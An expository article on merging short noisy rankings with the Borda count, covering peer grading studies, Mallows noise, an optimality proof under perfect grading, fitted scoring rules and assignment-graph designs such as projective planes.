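# Borda counts on noisy crowd rankings: how many pairwise orderings they recover, and what concentration bounds guarantee

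## The problem of merging many small rankings into one

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings into one. It is hardest when there are too many items for anyone to rank them all, so each person ranks only a few and a rule has to merge the short lists into a long one. For example, an exam might have 1,000 papers and no staff to mark them. Each of the 1,000 students ranks six other students' papers from best to worst, and the course needs a single ranking of all 1,000.

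Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014), in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, studied this problem for large online courses. They asked students for rankings because students have little practice in giving absolute marks, and because a student who wants to look good has a reason to mark everybody else down. They mostly merged the rankings with the Borda count, which gives each paper points for its position in each list and adds them up. The same problem comes up when paid annotators sort images or search results, when reviewers each read a few grant proposals, and when people compare answers written by AI systems. The lists stay short because every extra judgment takes time and money, as Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) point out for crowdsourcing in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*

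### Items, workers and a true order

An item is anything to be ranked in the final list, and n is the number of items. A worker is a person or model who ranks some of them. A worker's bundle is the set of items they receive, and k is its size. In the exam, n is 1,000 and k is 6. The course also assigns each paper to exactly six students, none of whom is its author.

A pairwise relation is the order of two items in a ranking. A full ranking of n items settles n(n − 1)/2 of these, or 499,500 for 1,000 papers. Each student ranks six papers, which form 15 pairs, so 1,000 students compare at most 15,000 pairs directly, or 3 per cent of the total. For the remaining pairs, no student has seen both papers, so the merging rule has to infer their order from how each paper ranked against others.

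Calling an order right or wrong assumes a ground truth, a true ranking of the items that exists before anyone judges them and that the merged ranking should match. Experimenters can sometimes construct one. In *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (2016), Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris wrote answers of varying correctness to three exam questions and combined them into 1,536 artificial papers. They chose each bundle of six so that if one paper was better than another on one question, it was not worse on either of the others. The true order within a bundle was therefore the same under any weighting of the questions. Real essays have no such guaranteed order, and people who compare AI answers may want different things.

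Voting theorists have treated rankings both as preferences and as fallible judgments since the eighteenth century. Jean-Charles de Borda presented his points system to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770, and it appeared in print in 1784. In *On elections by ballot*, he wanted the result to express "the wish of the electors" and showed that counting only first places can fail to do this. In his example, 8 of 21 electors put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first, so A wins, although the other 13 would put both B and C above A. In a 1785 book, the Marquis de Condorcet treated votes as judgments that can be mistaken. He assumed that each voter orders any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability above one half, and looked for the ranking most likely to be correct.

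Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguish voting as a compromise between wishes from voting as a set of noisy estimates of a correct outcome. Borda and Condorcet do not fit neatly on opposite sides of this distinction. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, puts the eighteenth-century founders as a group on the truth-seeking side, and Borda's own memoir mentions the candidates' "merit" as well as the electors' wishes. Peer grading applies Borda's rule to Condorcet's question of which outcome is correct. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, gives some support for this pairing by showing that in some situations Borda's rule gives a sharper estimate of the best alternative than Condorcet's own principle, which picks the candidate who beats every other by a majority.

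### Counting the pairs that come out right

Suppose the true order of four items is A, B, C, D, and the merged ranking is B, A, D, C. The merged ranking orders four of the six pairs correctly and reverses the other two, (A, B) and (C, D).

| Pair | True order | Merged ranking | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A first | B first | no |
| A, C | A first | A first | yes |
| A, D | A first | A first | yes |
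| B, C | B first | B first | yes |
| B, D | B first | B first | yes |
| C, D | C first | D first | no |

The number of pairs on which two rankings disagree is their Kendall tau distance, which here is 2. It is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one list into the other. The recovered fraction is the share of all pairs that the merged ranking puts in the true order, here 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent. With d for the Kendall tau distance,

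recovered fraction = 1 − d / (n(n − 1)/2).

If the true order is A, B, C, D, the ranking B, A, D, C puts every item in the wrong position but still orders two thirds of the pairs correctly. The ranking D, A, B, C also puts every item in the wrong position, but it orders only half the pairs correctly. Its distance from the true order is 3 because D is ranked above A, B and C, which are in the correct order among themselves.

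Random guessing also recovers half of the pairs on average, whatever the number of items, because a list in random order puts any given pair the right way round with probability 1/2. With four items, a random list can by chance recover anything from none of the pairs to all of them. With 1,000 items, the standard deviation of the recovered fraction is only about one percentage point, so a random list almost always scores close to 50 per cent. In the exam, a rule that used only the direct comparisons and guessed every other pair at random would get about 51.5 per cent, even if no student ever made a mistake. The useful range is therefore 50 to 100 per cent, and a method that scores 75 per cent is halfway between guessing and the complete true order.

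### Chance in the bundles, and mistakes in the rankings

A merged ranking can be wrong even when every worker is right. Suppose a paper truly ranks 300th out of 1,000. Each of the other five papers in its bundle is worse with probability of about 0.7, so it comes first in roughly one bundle in six (0.7 to the fifth power is 0.17) and third or lower in almost half. Its position varies with the other papers in the bundle, and averaging over six bundles only partly evens this out.

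For some pairs, no method can do better than chance. Suppose two papers are neighbours in the true order and no bundle contains both. As Caragiannis and colleagues observed in 2014, swapping them in the true order would not change any student's list. Any rule that uses only the lists must therefore give the same answer for both orders, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

To isolate this kind of error, Caragiannis and colleagues assume perfect grading, meaning that every worker ranks her bundle in the true order. In the 2016 paper they call this assumption unrealistic and keep it as an extreme case. In their simulations of an exam with 1,023 papers and randomly assigned bundles of six, the Borda count recovered 92.0 per cent of all pairs under perfect grading. The other 8 per cent were lost to chance in how the bundles were assigned, so flawless professional graders with the same bundles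 would lose them too. When Caragiannis and colleagues left out pairs of papers whose true ranks differ by less than 5 per cent of the class size, the recovered fraction rose to 95.5 per cent. From these figures, such pairs make up about a tenth of all pairs but nearly half of the errors.

Mistakes by the workers themselves need a model. The usual one is Mallows noise, which the statistician Colin Mallows described in 1957. A worker with the true order σ in front of her produces the ranking π with probability

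P(π) = φ^d(π, σ) / Z,

where d is the Kendall tau distance and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Each pair that the ranking gets wrong multiplies its probability by φ. At φ = 0 only the true order ever occurs, which is perfect grading, and at φ = 1 all orders are equally likely. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For a bundle of k items it is the product (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(k−1)), a closed form that *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) counts among the model's most remarkable properties.

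For three items in the true order A, B, C and φ = 0.5, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. The six possible rankings then have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Pairs wrong | Weight φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 8/21 = 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 4/21 = 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 4/21 = 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.25 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 1/21 = 0.048 |

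The completely correct order is the most likely single outcome, and yet this worker gets something wrong 62 per cent of the time.

A second way to produce the same distribution goes back to Condorcet. The worker decides each pair separately, choosing the true order with probability p. If the answers are circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, she discards them all and starts again. Caragiannis and colleagues link the two descriptions by φ = (1 − p)/p, so φ = 0.5 corresponds to p = 2/3. With three items, the three decisions have eight possible outcomes, of which two are circular, with probabilities 4/27 and 2/27. The order A, B, C has probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. Dividing by the 21/27 that remains after removing the circular outcomes gives 8/21, which matches the table, and the other five orders match too.

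Restarting whenever a worker's pairwise answers are inconsistent is harmless for three items but becomes a practical obstacle for long lists. A worker who guesses every pair at random gets a consistent ranking of six items about once in 46 attempts, and of twelve items about once in 150 billion. The 2014 simulations are missing some results for bundles of twelve with very noisy workers because the program never finished.

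Restarting also changes the odds for individual pairs. In the table above, A stands before B in 14 cases out of 21, which is still 2/3, and the same holds for B and C. But A stands before C in 16 out of 21, or 76 per cent, since a circular set of answers is more likely to have that pair wrong. In general, two items that are i places apart in the true order of the bundle come out correctly with probability

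(i + 1)/(1 − φ^(i+1)) − i/(1 − φ^i).

For the best and the worst of six items at φ = 0.5, this gives 93 per cent. The model's weakness as a description of people is that i counts places within the bundle. If a student's bundle contains the best paper in the class and the 900th, with none in between, then under the model she swaps them one time in three, as often as she would swap the 400th and the 401st. A real student would rarely rank the 900th paper above the best.

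Workers also differ in accuracy, so Caragiannis and colleagues gave each simulated student her own p, drawn uniformly between 1/2 and 1, which also determined the quality of her exam paper. With 10,000 such students and bundles of six, the Borda count recovered 84.4 per cent of the pairs, against 92.0 per cent with perfect graders. The students' mistakes therefore lowered recovery by 7.6 percentage points, about as much as the 8.0 points lost to chance in the bundles.

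For the 2016 paper, 136 real students on a computational complexity course each ranked six of the artificial papers, whose true order was certain. Only 46 per cent put the best paper first, compared with 63 per cent of the simulated students. When the simulation copied the real class's behaviour, the recovered fraction fell to 79.6 per cent. These students had never ranked papers before and came from one course at one Greek university, so the figure may be a poor guide to how trained annotators would perform.

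## The Borda score and why adding positions works

A worker who ranks k items gives k points to the item in first place, k − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1 for the last. An item's Borda score is the total points it gets from the workers who rank it. The merged ranking lists the items from highest score to lowest, breaking ties at random. In the exam with bundles of six, a paper that comes first once, second four times and fifth once scores 6 + 4 × 5 + 2 = 28, on a scale from 6 to 36. Caragiannis and colleagues mention that the US National Science Foundation used a Borda-like method on research proposals in 2013.

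### Points as wins

In a bundle of k items, the item in position p stands above k − p others and receives k + 1 − p points, which is 1 + (k − p). It gets one point for being in the bundle and one more for each item below it. Adding this up over all bundles gives

Borda score = number of appearances + number of wins,

where a win means that one worker placed the item above one other item. The paper with 28 points has 6 appearances and 22 wins in 30 comparisons. No assumption about the workers goes into this identity, which holds just as well for rankings made at random.

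Every paper in the exam appears six times, so sorting by score is the same as sorting by wins. Points of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 therefore give the same list as points of 6 down to 1. If some items appear more often than others, they can gain points just by appearing, so wins divided by comparisons is a fairer score.

Counting wins explains how Borda can order two papers that nobody has compared. If the course assigns papers to bundles at random, each of a paper's 30 comparisons is against a random member of the class, and the share it wins estimates how often it would beat a random opponent. Under perfect grading, the paper of true rank r beats a random opponent with probability (n − r)/(n − 1), so its expected score is

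k + k(k − 1)(n − r)/(n − 1).

The 300th of 1,000 papers has an expected score of 27.0. The score gap, meaning the expected difference between two items' scores, is only 0.03 points for neighbours in the true order, but 12 points for the 300th and 700th papers. Luck in the draw of opponents changes a score by much more than 0.03 points. The 300th paper's score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which corresponds to some 80 places in the true order. Borda therefore separates distant papers reliably but does little better than guessing between close ones.

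### Seven items, three per worker

If every item meets every other item equally often, an item's score no longer depends on luck in which items it is compared with. A 2014 paper by Caragiannis and colleagues gives a small example in which seven workers each rank three of seven items. Number the items 1 to 7 from best to worst. Three bundles contain item 1, namely {1,2,3}, {1,4,5} and {1,6,7}. Two more contain item 2, which are {2,4,6} and {2,5,7}, and the last two contain item 3, which are {3,4,7} and {3,5,6}. Each of the 21 pairs occurs in exactly one bundle.

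Under perfect grading, item 4 comes second in all three of its bundles and scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. In general, the item of rank r meets each of the other six once and beats the 7 − r items below it. It gets one point for each of its three appearances and one for each item it beats, so it scores 3 + (7 − r) = 10 − r. The scores run from 9 down to 3 with no ties, so the merged order is exact.

The table shows what happens to the scores when one worker makes a mistake and the other six stay perfect.

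| Item | No mistakes | {1,2,3} ranked 1, 3, 2 | {3,4,7} ranked 3, 7, 4 | {3,4,7} ranked 7, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Pairs wrong, on average | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

Swapping two neighbours in a bundle takes one point from one item and gives it to the other. When the worker with {1,2,3} swaps items 2 and 3, their scores trade places, so the merged ranking also has them in the wrong order. The worker who swaps items 4 and 7 makes a worse mistake, since they are three ranks apart, but item 4 still finishes above item 7 because the other workers' rankings outweigh hers. Her swap also leaves item 4 tied with item 5 and item 7 tied with item 6, and random tie-breaking gets each of these pairs wrong half the time.

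In the last column, one worker reverses her whole bundle. She gets three pairs wrong, and the merged ranking gets 3.5 wrong on average, including pairs with items 5 and 6, which she never saw. A rule that copied the 21 direct comparisons would contain only her three mistakes. Borda is useful when most pairs have no direct comparison because each worker's ranking also affects pairs she did not judge, but this means her mistakes can affect those pairs too.

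Borda can fail to recover the true order even when every pair meets at least once and every worker ranks correctly. Take five items, again numbered from best to worst, and the bundles {1,3,4}, {2,3,5}, {1,2,4}, {3,4,5} and {1,2,5}. Every pair occurs in some bundle, yet with correct rankings items 2 and 3 both score 7. Item 2 met the best item twice and lost both times, while item 3 met it only once. Caragiannis and colleagues note that, under perfect grading, Borda is certain to recover the true order, whatever it is, only if all pairs meet equally often. With six papers per bundle this is impossible for a class of more than 31, because each paper meets at most 30 others.

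### Is equal spacing the best choice?

Under Borda, moving from second place to first adds as many points as moving from sixth to fifth. The gain varies under other positional scoring rules, which also assign points by place. For example, approval voting could give one point to each of the top three places and nothing to the rest, and the harmonic rule gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Any such rule also discards information. Papers with positions 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 and 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 both have a Borda score of 28. A paper with positions 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 6 scores 26 and ranks below one with 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, which scores 27. Caragiannis and colleagues suggest that someone who knew the graders were careless might prefer the paper with three first places and attribute its fifth and sixth places to poor judgment.

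To allow for such readings, they define a much larger family of rules. An item's type is the sorted list of the positions it received. A type-ordering rule fixes an order of all possible types in advance and ranks items by it, breaking ties at random. For bundles of six there are 462 types, which Borda groups into 31 levels. The family includes every points system and many rules that no points system can reproduce.

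### Why Borda is optimal when workers make no mistakes

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that under perfect grading no type-ordering rule recovers more pairs in expectation than Borda. The proof assumes an infinite population, so an item's place in the true order is a number x between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), and a random opponent is better than the item with probability x. Opponents are drawn independently, and no two items meet the same opponent.

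Consider one bundle first. The item lands in position j exactly when j − 1 of its k − 1 opponents are better, which has probability

C(k − 1, j − 1) · x^(j − 1) · (1 − x)^(k − j),

where C(k − 1, j − 1) is the number of ways to choose the better opponents. To get the probability of a whole type σ, multiply these terms over the k bundles and count the orders in which the positions could have arrived. Every loss contributes a factor x and every win a factor 1 − x. With B(σ) for the Borda score of type σ, there are B(σ) − k wins and k² − B(σ) losses, so

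Pr(x gets σ) = c(σ) · x^(k² − B(σ)) · (1 − x)^(B(σ) − k).

The constant c(σ) depends on the type but not on x.

Now take two items with true places x < y, so that x is better, and two types σ and τ. Suppose one item received σ and the other τ. The question is how much more likely it is that the better item received σ than that it received τ. The constants cancel, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

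[ y(1 − x) / (x(1 − y)) ]^(B(σ) − B(τ)).

Since x < y, the quantity in square brackets is greater than 1, so the ratio is above 1 when σ has the higher Borda score, below 1 when τ does, and 1 when the scores are equal. For items at 0.3 and 0.4, one extra point makes it 1.56 times as likely that the higher-scoring item is the better one, and five extra points make it 9.1 times as likely.

What remains is to add this up. Let W(σ, τ) be the total, over all pairs x < y, of the probability that the better item gets σ and the worse one τ:

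W(σ, τ) = ∫₀¹ ∫ₓ¹ Pr(x gets σ) · Pr(y gets τ) dy dx.

A rule that puts σ above τ gets W(σ, τ) right and W(τ, σ) wrong. The expected recovered fraction is

2 · Σ W(σ, τ) + Σ W(σ, σ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of types with σ placed above τ, and the second covers pairs of items with the same type. (The published formula omits the factor 2, which makes no difference to which rule is best.) If B(σ) > B(τ), the ratio exceeds 1 for every x < y, and so W(σ, τ) is greater than W(τ, σ). For each pair of types, the better choice is thus to put the one with the higher Borda score first. These choices never contradict one another, because they all follow a single number, so a rule that sorts by Borda score makes the best choice for every pair at once. Between types with equal scores the order does not matter.

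The same argument works if some pairs count more than others, since the ratio favours the higher score for each pair separately. Borda stays optimal when only pairs that include a paper from the top tenth count, or only pairs at least 5 per cent of the class apart.

The formula for Pr(x gets σ) also explains the equal spacing. Under perfect grading, a paper's 30 comparisons are independent trials, each lost with probability x. A paper with positions 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 and a paper with positions 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 have both won 25 and lost 5. Only chance determined whether the five better opponents were in one bundle or spread across five. The number of wins contains all the information the positions give about x, so giving any position extra weight would only add noise.

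### What the assumptions leave out

Real classes are finite, and two papers in the same class can share opponents. In an appendix, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge to the formula above as n grows, with an error term of the order of k^(k² + 2k + 4)/n. For k = 6 the numerator is about 3 × 10⁴⁰, so the proof gives no assurance about any class that could exist. In simulations, however, the results were close to the theory. With perfect graders, Borda recovered an average of 92.02 per cent of pairs over 1,000 exams with 10,000 students each, against a predicted 92.01. With error-prone graders modelled on 241 students at the University of Patras, the prediction was 85.02 per cent, and simulated classes of 1,000 and 100 students reached 85.07 and 85.55 per cent respectively. The infinite population is evidently a good approximation even for fairly small classes.

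A second restriction is that a type-ordering rule uses only positions and ignores who the opponents were, so beating five strong papers counts for no more than beating five weak ones. Caragiannis (2017) reports in the survey *Recent Advances in Large-Scale Peer Grading* that a rule from outside the family, random serial dictatorship, clearly outperforms Borda when graders are perfect. This rule goes through the graders' rankings in random order and copies every pairwise relation that does not contradict one already copied. It then adds whatever follows by transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and fills the remaining gaps at random. It does poorly when graders make mistakes, since a wrong relation copied early blocks correct ones later. It is also so slow that Caragiannis and colleagues call running it on 10,000 rankings a computational challenge.

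### Noisy workers, and why fifth place can beat second

The proof no longer holds once workers make mistakes. An item's position then depends on both its true rank in the bundle and the worker's errors, and the probability of a type no longer reduces to a count of wins. Caragiannis and colleagues describe the average worker by a noise matrix, a k × k table of the probabilities that the item of true rank j in a bundle ends up in position i. From the matrix they compute W(σ, τ) for every pair of types, much as before, and look for the order of types with the largest total. The best choices for separate pairs can now form a cycle, which makes finding the best order hard in general. In practice, most of the 462 types are in no cycle. For Mallows noise with workers of varying accuracy, 453 are in no cycle, and the computed order is within a thousandth of a percentage point of the best possible.

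This order starts with the type 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, as expected. Next come five first places and a sixth, then five first places and a fifth, and then five first places and a second. So a paper that one worker ranked fifth beats a paper that the same worker ranked second and whose other rankings are the same.

No points system can produce this optimal order, even one that gives more points for a worse place. The order puts 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 above 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, which requires sixth place to earn more points than second. But it also puts 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 6 above 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, which requires second place to earn more than sixth.

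The reversal happens because a bad position can be evidence about the worker instead of the paper. For a paper with five first places, the main question about the sixth bundle is whether the paper was truly the best there or only the second best. The table gives the probability of each position in the two cases, from the noise matrix for workers whose accuracy p varies between 1/2 and 1, and how many times as likely the position is for the second-best paper.

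| Position received | Truly best in bundle | Truly second best | Ratio, workers of varying accuracy | Ratio, all workers at φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 17.5% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 51.1% | 2.92 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 1.88 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 1.55 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 4.8% | 1.41 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 1.34 | 2.00 |

Second place is strong evidence that the bundle held a better paper, because careful workers put the second-best paper there. Fifth place is weak evidence, because it mostly comes from workers who are close to guessing and might put any paper fifth. The optimal order does not follow the fourth column exactly (after sixth and fifth it goes second, fourth, third), partly because the paper might also have been third or lower in that bundle.

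The last column repeats the calculation for workers who all have φ = 0.5. Here the ratio rises steadily as the position gets worse, so fifth place counts against an item more than second place does, as expected. The reversal comes from mixing careful and careless workers, not from mistakes alone.

The exact order of the types deserves little weight, though. When Caragiannis and colleagues estimated the noise matrix from a sample of only 100 simulated graders, the type 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 dropped from second place to sixth. In that sample, one grader had put the best paper last and three had put the second-best last. The rule computed from this sample still recovered nearly as many pairs as the true optimum. In the four noisy populations they studied, the best rule recovered at most about one percentage point more of all pairs than Borda.

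### Fitting the points to known answers

A more modest way to improve on Borda is to keep a points system but choose the points from data. In *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*, Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016) assume that the true order of some pairs is known, perhaps from an expert's judgment, and look for the points that order as many of these pairs correctly as possible.

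Each pair whose order is known gives an inequality that the points must satisfy. In one worked example with four items per worker, item x₃ should rank above x₄. It has two more first places than x₄, seven fewer third places and one fewer last place. If s₁ to s₄ are the points for first to fourth place, the pair comes out right when 2s₁ − 7s₃ − s₄ > 0. Borda's points of 3, 2, 1, 0 give 6 − 7 = −1 and get the pair wrong, while points of 4, 4, 1, 0 give 8 − 7 = 1 and get it right. Borda fails here partly because x₄ appears in ten rankings and x₃ in only four. x₃ has a much higher win rate, with 9 wins in 12 comparisons against 10 in 30 for x₄.

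Finding the best points exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the bundle size, though not with the number of items. If bundles can be any size, even guaranteeing more than 23/24 of the best possible result is intractable in the worst case. For bundles of six, the exact algorithm was too slow in practice, so the team searched over points in steps of 0.05 or 0.02 instead.

In April 2016, 392 visitors to a technology exhibition in Patras each ranked six countries by population and six cities by cost of living, from lists of 48 countries and 36 cities. The experiment measured the fraction of pairwise orderings recovered from these rankings.

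| Points | Countries | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Best fitted points | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| Harmonic (1, 1/2, …, 1/6) | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Borda | 80.0% | 82.1% |

The fitted points for countries were 1, 0.5, 0.35, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, so first place received twice as many points as second. Perhaps visitors could pick out the largest country in a list but were unsure about the others. For cities the points were 1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.24 and 0, and the largest drop came after second place.

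Fitted points beat Borda by just under two percentage points in both cases. This probably overstates the gain, since the same pairs were used to choose the points and to score them. In repeated simulations, the best points differed widely between runs, but the recovered fraction hardly changed. This suggests that many different sets of points do about equally well, and that a fitted set may be of little use for new items. The harmonic points needed no fitting and also beat Borda on the visitors' rankings, but with simulated workers they did worse than Borda in all four settings, by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

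## The assignment graph: who ranks which items

Fitting Borda's points to data improved its result by about two percentage points. The choice of who ranks which items can matter far more. When students rank without error and each ranks six papers, one way of handing out the papers recovers the order of 92 per cent of all pairs, and another recovers 82 per cent.

### Overlap and girth

An assignment graph has a node for each item and each worker, and an edge joins each item to every worker who ranks it. In the main model there are n items and n workers, and the graph is k-regular, meaning that k workers rank each item and each worker ranks k items.

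Suppose four workers each rank two of the items A, B, C and D. In a ring design, worker 1 ranks A and B, worker 2 ranks B and C, worker 3 ranks C and D, and worker 4 ranks D and A. In a doubled design, workers 1 and 2 both rank A and B, and workers 3 and 4 rank C and D. Both assignment graphs are 2-regular.

The overlap λ of two items is the number of workers who rank both. In the ring, A has an overlap of 1 with B, 1 with D and 0 with C. In the doubled design, it has an overlap of 2 with B and 0 with the others. A's overlaps add up to 2 in both designs. In general, one item's overlaps with all the others add up to k(k − 1), because each of its k bundles contains k − 1 other items. A design can only change whether this total is spread over many items or concentrated on a few.

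Girth is the length of the shortest cycle, where a cycle is a closed route along the lines that uses no line twice. In the doubled design, the route from A to worker 1 to B to worker 2 and back to A has four steps, so the girth is 4. The ring's only cycle passes through all eight dots, so its girth is 8. Every cycle in a two-sided graph has even length, and a cycle of length 4 exists exactly when two items share two workers. A girth of at least 6 therefore means that no overlap exceeds 1. The seven-item design of the previous section, in which every pair meets once, has girth 6.

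### Random placement

The graph fixes only a pattern, and the organiser assigns items to its dots at random before the workers start. Under perfect grading, all the randomness in the result comes from this assignment and from any random choices made in drawing the graph. The assignment also makes each item's opponents a random sample of the other items. The proof's probabilities come from this random sampling.

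Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D. In the ring, A is never compared with the item opposite it, and the result depends only on which item that is. If it is B, then A and B both beat C and D, so A ties with B, C ties with D, and Borda recovers 5 of the 6 pairs on average. If it is C or D, only B and C tie, and Borda recovers 5.5. Across the three equally likely cases, Borda recovers an average of 89 per cent of the pairs. In the doubled design, it recovers 4 pairs if A shares its workers with B and 5 in the other two cases, an average of 78 per cent.

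Without the shuffle, Borda can do little better than guessing. Suppose the same six students always rank the same six papers, and the papers are grouped by quality, with the six best in one group, the next six in another, and so on. Under perfect grading, the papers in each group score 36, 30, and so on down to 6. The sixth-best paper in the class then scores 6, and the best paper in the worst group scores 36. Borda would recover barely more than 50 per cent of the pairs.

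### Certainty needs bundles of about √n

As the first section explained, if two neighbours in the true order share no bundle, swapping them changes no perfect worker's list. Caragiannis and colleagues use this to show that if a design never puts two items in the same bundle, those two may be the best and second best, and then no merging rule can tell which is which.

To guarantee the complete true order, a design must therefore bring every pair together in some bundle. With perfect workers this is also enough, because the organiser can then read off each pair directly. Since an item meets at most k(k − 1) others, certainty requires

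k(k − 1) ≥ n − 1,

which means that k must grow roughly like the square root of n. For 1,000 items, k = 32 allows 992 meetings, seven too few, so the smallest possible bundle has 33 items. For 10,000 items it has 101. A student who can manage six essays will not rank 33 of them, let alone 101.

Hiring more people does not help much if the bundles stay small. Gelles, Lotker and Mallmann-Trenn (*Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators*, 2024) apply the same swap argument to any number of workers, with a conference programme committee as their example. A reviewer with k papers settles k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so covering every pair of n submissions takes at least n(n − 1)/(k(k − 1)) reviewers. With 1,000 submissions and six papers per reviewer, that minimum is 33,300. The paper also gives a simple design for any n and k, in which the chair divides the submissions into groups of k/2 and gives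 each pair of groups to one reviewer. This design takes 55,611 reviewers in the example and never needs more than three times the minimum.

A second round of reviewing lowers the number of reviewers needed, because the chair can use the first round's results to choose which papers to compare. In the first round, reviewers compare all the papers with a random set of reference papers. In the second, they compare two papers only if both fell between the same two neighbouring references. For small bundles, the number of reviewers then grows like n^(3/2)/k² instead of n²/k².

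### A design that meets the limit

For some sizes, a design exists in which every pair meets exactly once and no comparison goes to waste. Caragiannis and colleagues construct one with n = p² + p + 1 items and bundles of k = p + 1 for any prime p. Arrange p² of the items in a square grid with p columns and p rows, both numbered from 0 to p − 1, and write w(i, j) for the item in column i and row j. Call the remaining p + 1 items u and v(0), …, v(p − 1). The bundles are:

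- u together with all the v items;
- for each column i, u together with the p items in that column;
- for each slope s and each starting row i, v(s) together with the items w(j, i + js) for j = 0, …, p − 1, where row numbers wrap round after p − 1.

A sloping bundle follows a straight line across the grid, starting in row i of column 0 and climbing s rows with every column. In total there are 1 + p + p² bundles of p + 1 items each, and every item belongs to p + 1 bundles.

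To see that every pair meets, start with the extra items. Item u meets the v items in the first bundle and every grid item in a column bundle, and the v items also meet each other in the first bundle. Item v(s) meets the grid item w(j, m) on the line of slope s that starts in row m − js. Two grid items in the same column meet in that column's bundle. If they are in different columns, say w(a, b) and w(c, d), they need a common slope s with

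(c − a) · s = d − b, up to multiples of p.

Because p is prime and c − a is not a multiple of p, exactly one s solves this equation, so every pair meets at least once. The bundles contain n · k(k − 1)/2 pairs in total, which equals n(n − 1)/2, so no pair meets twice.

With p = 2, the construction gives the seven-item design of the previous section, and with p = 5 it gives 31 items in bundles of six. It breaks down if p is not prime. With p = 4, the equation 2s = 1 has no solution modulo 4, so w(0, 0) never meets w(2, 1), and 2s = 2 has two solutions, so w(0, 0) meets w(2, 2) twice.

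Geometers call such a design a projective plane, with items as points and bundles as lines. Gelles and colleagues note that one exists whenever k − 1 is a power of a prime. This adds k = 5, though that case needs a different kind of arithmetic. None exists for k = 7 or k = 11. Near 1,000 items, p = 31 gives 993 items in bundles of 32, and the prime power 32 gives 1,057 items in bundles of 33. Near 10,000, p = 97 gives 9,507 items in bundles of 98.

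### Three designs with the same workload

Bundles of six cannot guarantee the whole order of a large class, so the practical question is how much of it they recover. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated perfect grading with about 1,000 papers and three kinds of assignment graph. The first was a random k-regular graph. The second consisted of many separate copies of the projective-plane design. At k = 6, for example, students were split into 33 groups of 31, and each student ranked papers only from their own group. In the third, groups of k students all ranked the same k papers, so each group formed a complete graph, with every student linked to every paper.

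The table shows the average percentage of pairs recovered over 50 runs. Besides Borda, it includes random serial dictatorship (RSD), the slower rule from the previous section. RSD copies the workers' pairwise relations, chains them together and guesses the rest.

| k | n | Random, Borda | Random, RSD | Girth 6, Borda | Girth 6, RSD | Complete, Borda | Complete, RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
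| 2 | 1,002 | 73.3 | 62.7 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 1,001 | 83.0 | 77.2 | 83.2 | 66.0 | 73.1 | 60.2 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 68.7 | 77.1 | 62.2 |
| 6 | 1,023 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 72.7 | 81.6 | 65.2 |
| 8 | 1,026 | 94.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 72.8 | 84.3 | 66.5 |
| 12 | 1,064 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

Borda does much worse on the complete graphs than on the other two designs. Six perfect students who rank the same six papers hand in identical lists, so five of the lists add nothing. Only six different scores are possible, so about 170 papers tie on each. In the girth-6 design the scores run from 6 to 36, and 33 papers share each one.

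A paper's expected score is the same in all three designs, but the variance of its score depends on overlap. A paper's wins are a sum over its opponents, and an opponent met λ times counts λ times. The variance is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps, and the proof of Borda's guarantee uses a similar sum, written θ. The squares add up to k(k − 1) if all overlaps are 0 or 1, and to k times as much, k²(k − 1), in a complete graph. For the paper ranked 300th in a class of 1,000 with bundles of six, this raises the standard deviation of the score from about 2.5 points to about 6.1, equivalent to a rise from about 80 places in the true order to about 200.

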